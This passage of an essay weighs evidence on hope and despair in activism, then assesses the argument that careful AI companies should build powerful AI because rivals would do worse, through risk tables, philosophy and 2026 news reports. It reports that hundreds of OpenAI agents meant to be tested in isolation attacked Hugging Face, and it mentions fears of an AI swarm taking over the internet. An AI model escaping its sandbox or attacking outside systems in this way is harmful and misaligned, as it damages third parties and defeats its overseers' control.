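Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 quantitative studies of hope and engagement with climate change. They found that the relationship between hope and engagement depends greatly on what people hope for.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with engagement | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of all kinds, on average | 0.18 | 3% |
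| Hope about taking action oneself | 0.40 | 16% |
| Hope because climate change is not a problem | −0.40 | 16% |
| Hope about climate change in general | 0.13 | 2% |
| General hopefulness | 0.20 | 4% |

The negative figure makes sense, because people who think there is no problem have little reason to act. But the positive figures do not establish that hope causes engagement, since people may become more hopeful because they have joined a campaign and made friends there. Experiments that try to make people hopeful are better evidence of cause, and they increased engagement by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. If engagement follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more engaged than one from the comparison group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

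Pessimistic messages can also work. In a 2020 study, Brandi Morris and colleagues compared how climate appeals with optimistic, pessimistic and fatalistic endings affected people's perception of risk and their behaviour (Faunalytics, *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*). *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that pessimistic endings could produce more engagement than optimistic ones.

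This is consistent with the meta-analysis. An appeal can have a bleak ending and still leave readers believing they can do something, and hope about one's own actions is the kind most strongly associated with engagement. Researchers writing for Resilience similarly say that frightening messages work only when they also increase people's sense that they can act.

*Can You Picture It* (Troy et al., 2025) found both benefits and risks in positive messages about the climate's future. Some readers may silently argue against such a message, which can weaken its effect. The response also depends on whether people already believe that governments and citizens can solve the problem, so a hopeful message may have the least effect on those who have lost that belief.

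These experiments cannot settle whether people who already work on a catastrophe should be hopeful. Reading an appeal is very different from spending ten years on a problem and watching it get worse. We also cannot infer from a small average rise in engagement whether hope would keep a full-time campaigner in her job longer or make her better at choosing projects.

Menges and Altehenger describe a 2024 paper in which Lucy Bird and colleagues asked supporters of racial equality and climate justice movements about political despair. In all three of the paper's studies, people who felt more despair also took more conventional action, such as voting, signing petitions and attending peaceful demonstrations. Menges and Altehenger also cite the sociologist Deborah Gould, who argues that widespread despair preceded and accompanied the rise of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the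 mid-1980s.

Despair clearly does not stop everyone, but these results do not establish that it helps. People who care most about a cause may both despair more and do more. Studies of current supporters can also miss those who have left. Suppose 100 activists fall into despair, 60 quit and the other 40 work harder. In a survey of the remaining activists, despair would go with greater effort, even though more than half of those who despaired had quit. Researchers would have to follow the same activists for years, including those who quit, to find out whether despair drives people away.

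## Building dangerous AI because others would build it worse

Some people who work on a likely catastrophe quit because they think their employer is increasing the risk. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training new AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered their safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

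Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk appeared earlier, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was trying its best. He disagreed with Coxon about whether to go on working there, and he kept his job.

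The usual defence of staying, and of building the technology at all, is an argument about rivals:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon whether or not careful developers take part.
2. The outcome will be less bad if careful developers lead.
3. By taking part, they do not add more risk than they remove.
4. They have no better course open to them.
5. They would stop if any of these claims turned out to be false.

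So careful developers should build powerful AI, even though it might kill everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay, Amodei defends something close to each premise. He also has a reason that does not depend on rivals, the good that AI could do in medicine and science. A separate objection, which applies even if all five premises are true, is that the people at risk have not agreed to the risk.

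### Whether others would build it anyway

The first premise is easier to believe about whether someone will build powerful AI than about when. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto observes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier progress and thinks others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, either company could relieve much of the pressure on the other by stopping. Even a short delay might be valuable. Amodei himself writes in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

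Each company also cites the others as its reason for continuing. Irving thinks they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that each could stop unilaterally, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former staff of the leading companies.

The premise would be in doubt if a leading company stopped for several months and its rivals slowed down too. No leading company has tried stopping for that long. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Two weeks is too short to tell whether a competitor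 would have slowed down too.

Rivals sometimes copy less demanding kinds of restraint. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is some evidence that one company's conduct affects another's, though admitting outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

### Whether a careful leader makes AI safer

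Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a few recruits choose the company because of it. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After several do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, since it has the most influence.

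This is a believable account of how good practices spread, but a company can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, it hardly matters who builds one first. If alignment is easy, a careless company might manage it too. The second premise is most plausible if alignment is hard enough that a careless company would fail but a careful one could succeed.

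The premise is also suspicious because every company can apply it to itself. According to a commentary on NDTV, each developer doubts its rivals' judgement and so would rather be the responsible one that gets there first, but at most one of them can be the most careful. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic races because it believes it is the only responsible lab. Coxon may well think Anthropic is more responsible than OpenAI, which he said had not grasped the stakes, but he still resigned from Anthropic.

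To test the premise that others would build dangerous AI less safely, outsiders would need to compare the companies' safeguards and accidents. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. If inspectors found that its models escaped control as often as everyone else's, there would be little case left for letting it lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Until they do, the public has to rely largely on what the companies publish about themselves.

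### The effect on the race

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent if a careful company stayed out. Taking part lets it cut that risk by 2 percentage points through its research and its example. But its models also push its rivals to hurry, which leaves everyone less time to solve alignment and adds 3 points. The company has then raised the risk to 21 per cent, even if its own models are the safest in the world. The extra point amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

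The result depends on how much sooner the company causes powerful AI to arrive. If each lost month adds half a point to the risk, 3 points correspond to six months. Taking part would lower the risk only if the company brought powerful AI forward by less than four months.

Nobody has measured how much risk Anthropic removes or how much it adds. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension. He thinks its record supports the strategy, and mentions times when it gave up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices are good evidence that the company removes some risk, but much weaker evidence about how much it adds, because that depends on what its competitors would have done if it had never existed. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards better safety practices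 and a race towards superintelligence at the same time.

People inside the company are likely to notice the 2 points more easily than the 3, because they can read their own safety research but cannot see the schedule a rival would have kept without them. They also have reasons to want the answer to favour them. Häggström, who thinks ambition drives Amodei more than money does, warns that high intelligence does not protect anyone against motivated reasoning. That is a reason for somebody else to check Amodei's estimate, though it doesn't refute him.

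Founding a company and continuing to run it are different choices, and the figures may differ for each. Suppose the rivals would now race at nearly full speed without the company, so that staying adds only 1 point of risk and still removes 2. Staying is then better, with a risk of 19 per cent instead of 20, even if founding the company was a mistake. This is probably the builders' best argument today, and Coxon's complaint about the past would not rebut it. But a company that helped to start the race should be uncomfortable using the race as an excuse. It may also owe the public something for the earlier harm, such as more money for safety research or more support for laws that restrict the company.

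### Better courses than leading the race

A careful company could also stay in the race without leading it. Amodei grants in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and Mowshowitz makes the same point against him. Suppose that by following slightly behind the leader, the company removed 1.5 points of risk instead of 2 and added 1 instead of 3. The risk would be 19.5 per cent, which is lower than if it led or stayed out. The company would have less revenue and influence, and it might fall too far behind to matter. But those drawbacks have to be weighed against the 3 points of risk that leading would add, and they do not show that leading is the best course.

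Agreement with rivals is another option. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. That may be true of companies that mainly want money or power, but not of a company whose only reason for racing is that its rivals would make AI more dangerous. Suppose such a company has one rival, and the risks are as follows.

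| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 20% | 15% |
| Company pauses | 22% | 8% |

If the rival races, the company should race too, because 20 per cent is lower than 22. If the rival pauses, the company should pause too, because 8 per cent is lower than 15. So the company needs some assurance that the rival will pause, but given that assurance, nobody would have to force the company to pause as well.

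The company doesn't need much assurance either. If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when 22(1 − *q*) + 8*q* is less than 20(1 − *q*) + 15*q*, that is, when *q* is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The company could also start again if the rival did not follow, which makes pausing safer still. The builders can reply that pausing alone would be far more dangerous than the table assumes. If it raised the risk to 40 per cent, the company would have to be about 74 per cent sure that its rival would pause. In either case, a company that wanted to race even after its rivals had stopped could not use them as its reason.

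Proposals for an agreement have existed for some time. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions: companies pause voluntarily under public pressure, they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, they hire one auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or the law requires them to test their models and pause when they find dangerous capabilities. The versions that bind every company give each one more assurance that the others will pause too.

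In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down AI that automates its own development. Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. On 4 September, a document from the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing immediately and let third parties verify it.

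In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments, but not a halt to training. He warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

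Other executives quickly approved, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the whole plan, and that large investments in more capable systems continued. Still, once the heads of rival companies say publicly that they want to slow down, none of them can treat the others' speed as something they have no influence over. They can at least ask one another, in public, what conditions would be enough for them to slow down.

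The fourth premise is therefore weak, unless the companies have seriously tried these options and failed. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, doubts that Anthropic has. He reports that it circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only by proving to a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. If a company says only government can solve the problem and then helps write a law that makes it hard for government to act, critics have good reason to doubt the premise. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for legislation that limits how fast AI can improve itself and allows states to go further.

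### Whether the company would stop

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's reason was that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. The pledge was the one promise that was supposed to limit this argument for building dangerous AI.

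If pausing while rivals continued would increase the danger, a careful company should not promise to do so. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise. Suppose Anthropic came to believe that its next model had a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a rival's would have a 65 per cent chance. By the reasoning that led it to drop the pledge, it should build the model. Yet Amodei writes that if the company ever came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". He needs to explain why rivals would be a reason to continue in the first case but not in the second. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice that it could not build AI safely, or why it would then stop.

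Philosophers have a well-known puzzle about promises of this kind. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a new book and is the best person to do it. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which is worse than letting someone less qualified do it. Possibilists say he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought to decline, because he would not actually write the review.

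A careful AI company is in a similar position. Say the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if it joins the race and stops when its models become too dangerous, 20 per cent if it stays out, and 25 per cent if it joins and fails to stop. A possibilist would tell it to join and then stop. An actualist would first ask whether it will stop. If the chance that it will stop is *s*, the expected risk from joining is 15*s* + 25(1 − *s*) per cent, which is below 20 per cent only when *s* is more than one half.

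Critics of actualism usually complain that it lets people escape a duty by pointing to their own faults, as Professor Procrastinate does when he gets out of writing a review because he is lazy. The complaint has less force here, because the company's weakness would be a reason for it to give up power and money. It should not be able to gain both by promising a restraint it won't show. Actualism is the better guide for anyone deciding whether to trust the company, though the company would still be at fault for failing to stop.

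Possibilists and actualists agree that the company must take its rivals' conduct as given, because it does not control what they do. But the leading companies could stop the race together, and if they act as a group, the group itself is at fault for their recklessness. An executive who says "we should all slow down" and then predicts that "we" won't is in much the same position as Procrastinate.

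The fifth premise may soon be tested. Parekh (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release. Some of the debate inside the companies was about whether to train new models at all. If the leaders came to share this view and trained the next models anyway, the premise would be false. The premise would be easier to believe if they published in advance which findings would make them stop, and let the outside evaluators announce when those findings had occurred. Otherwise, a company with a nearly finished model could decide that the danger is slightly less than it had feared, and continue.

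### George and the keener chemist

So far the argument has been about companies. Employees and governments have other options, and different people might take their place.

| | Main options | Who might act instead |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Stay, object, change jobs, resign, speak out | Another applicant |
| Company | Lead, follow, pause, stop, support regulation | A rival company |
| Government | Set limits for every company, negotiate with other countries | Another government |

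In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams imagines George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the post will probably go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with greater zeal.

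George would support his family and slow down the weapons by accepting, so it seems a utilitarian would have to tell him to accept. Williams doubts that this is the right answer. George has built his life partly around commitments like this one, and Williams thinks it unreasonable to expect him to drop them whenever other people's plans make that the option with the best results.

The example supports AI builders less than it seems to, even if George should take the job. George would do good by being worse at the work than the man who would otherwise get the job. A company that has to lead cannot do that, because it must work at least as fast as its rivals. The example better fits a researcher who would use the job to slow a dangerous project or make it safer, but a worker hired to make models more powerful usually has to do so to keep the job.

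An employee might also say that she is only one of thousands. Jonathan Glover answered this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) with a case that resembles the torture machine with a thousand switches. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit has taken a hundred beans, which is as much food as a whole lunch.

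The excuse that someone else would do it is different, because it may be true. If one bandit stays at home and another takes the beans he would have taken, the villagers are no better off. The commentary on NDTV predicts that companies will replace the staff who quit over safety. But how much difference quitting makes depends on the job. If a company needs three months to find someone equally good, it loses three months of work. The replacement may also come from a rival, which then has a vacancy of its own. Some of this research also requires skills that few people have.

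The case for staying is also weaker for people who are easy to replace. A safety researcher whose successor would be just as good does little by staying, and could perhaps do more at a university or government institute. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. That is the right test, provided he compares his work with what his successor would do and with what he could do elsewhere.

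One public resignation could do more to change a company than years of polite objection inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that his post had over 115 million views within a day or so. Because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation, his warning was harder to dismiss as marketing. Wiblin argues that companies respond to this kind of pressure because they fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys.

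Staff who stay can sometimes speak just as openly. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best example. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *safety researchers should take public stance* expects most such statements either to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce the speaker's influence. Staff who keep quiet for that reason risk the effectiveness trap, described earlier, in which officials stay silent to preserve influence they never use. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises a *New York Magazine* article in which former employees describe leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Repeated promises of this kind suggest that an employee has little influence to preserve.

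Not everyone who resigns is making Coxon's point about extinction. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards research team, writing that "the world is in peril", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Hitzig objected mainly to advertising in ChatGPT. The people who stay are not a fair sample either, since the most worried may already have gone. Their absence is also a drawback of resigning. If the most careful fifth of a company's staff leave, the other four-fifths will train the next model, even if the resignations make a powerful point.

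### Complicity

A person can be to blame for helping with a wrong even when it would have happened without her. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the helper acts, how much her act contributes, and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity can be justified. One of their examples is the aid agencies that fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide in camps controlled by some of its perpetrators. The agencies had a strong reason to stay, but their help to the killers still did harm.

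Applied to AI, this gives a more exact answer than asking whether an employee is blameless. Nobody at these companies wants to cause extinction, so they share no evil purpose. But many of them know the danger, could work elsewhere and contribute a great deal. Someone who trains the most capable models contributes more to the danger than someone who tests them for hidden goals. Still, the company needs both, and good safety work may make it easier to sell the next model.

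Whether the researcher is complicit in a wrong depends on whether the company's argument holds. If all five premises are true, and the people at risk could reasonably accept them, she is helping with something justified. If her employer is adding a percentage point to the risk of extinction, she is helping to endanger everyone, and the fact that someone else would take her job reduces only the difference she makes. So she can't leave strategy to her managers. Coxon told *New York Magazine* that the work had at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he had thought he could leave the philosophy to other people. He changed his mind when he saw what the next models might be able to do.

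People in different roles can therefore reach different answers without being inconsistent. Staying seems easiest to justify for a safety researcher who would be hard to replace, has changed something at the company in the past year, and has told someone outside it what would make her leave. It seems hardest to justify for someone whose main job is making the models more powerful and who thinks the company should not be training them.

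### What only governments can do

A government cannot argue that one company it regulates should build dangerous AI because another would build it worse, since the government can restrain them all at once. If every American developer has to stop at the same point, none loses its place to a more reckless American competitor. A government can still make the argument about foreign rivals. Amodei believes a pause is infeasible and undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

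This is a serious worry, but its force depends on the size of the lead. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does, and both think it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would also slow China down, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. It suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them to other countries. If Chinese developers kept up their pace after American ones slowed, that would be strong evidence against the proposal.

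Governments have been less willing than the companies to slow down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". By November, Amodei notes, the White House had backed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord with the companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither measure limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

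The think tank IFP objects that "pacing" is too vague a word for a policy and that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases. Its moderate proposal would have experts specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, set thresholds for them, and give companies incentives to move resources away from that research when they cross a threshold. Little would be lost if the danger never appeared. But it would be hard to choose the thresholds before anyone knows where the danger begins, and to persuade a company to admit that it has crossed one.

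Those who want a complete halt think this is too little. Their case is strongest against builders who say they would gladly stop if everyone else did. A halt that bound every developer would meet that condition. Nobody would have to decide which company was the most careful, or trust any of them to stop at the right moment. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) quotes his view that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

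The case for a halt depends on enforcement. If only conscientious countries observed it, the least careful developers could take the lead, as the builders fear. A halt would also delay any cures AI might bring, so its supporters need to explain how long it should last and what would end it.

The people building AI also have a question to answer. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If he would, his company should be working for one, and should treat each month by which it speeds up the race as a setback to that effort. If he wouldn't, rivals are not his real reason for building AI, and he would have to persuade people that AI's benefits justify the risk, when they have never been asked whether they want to take it.
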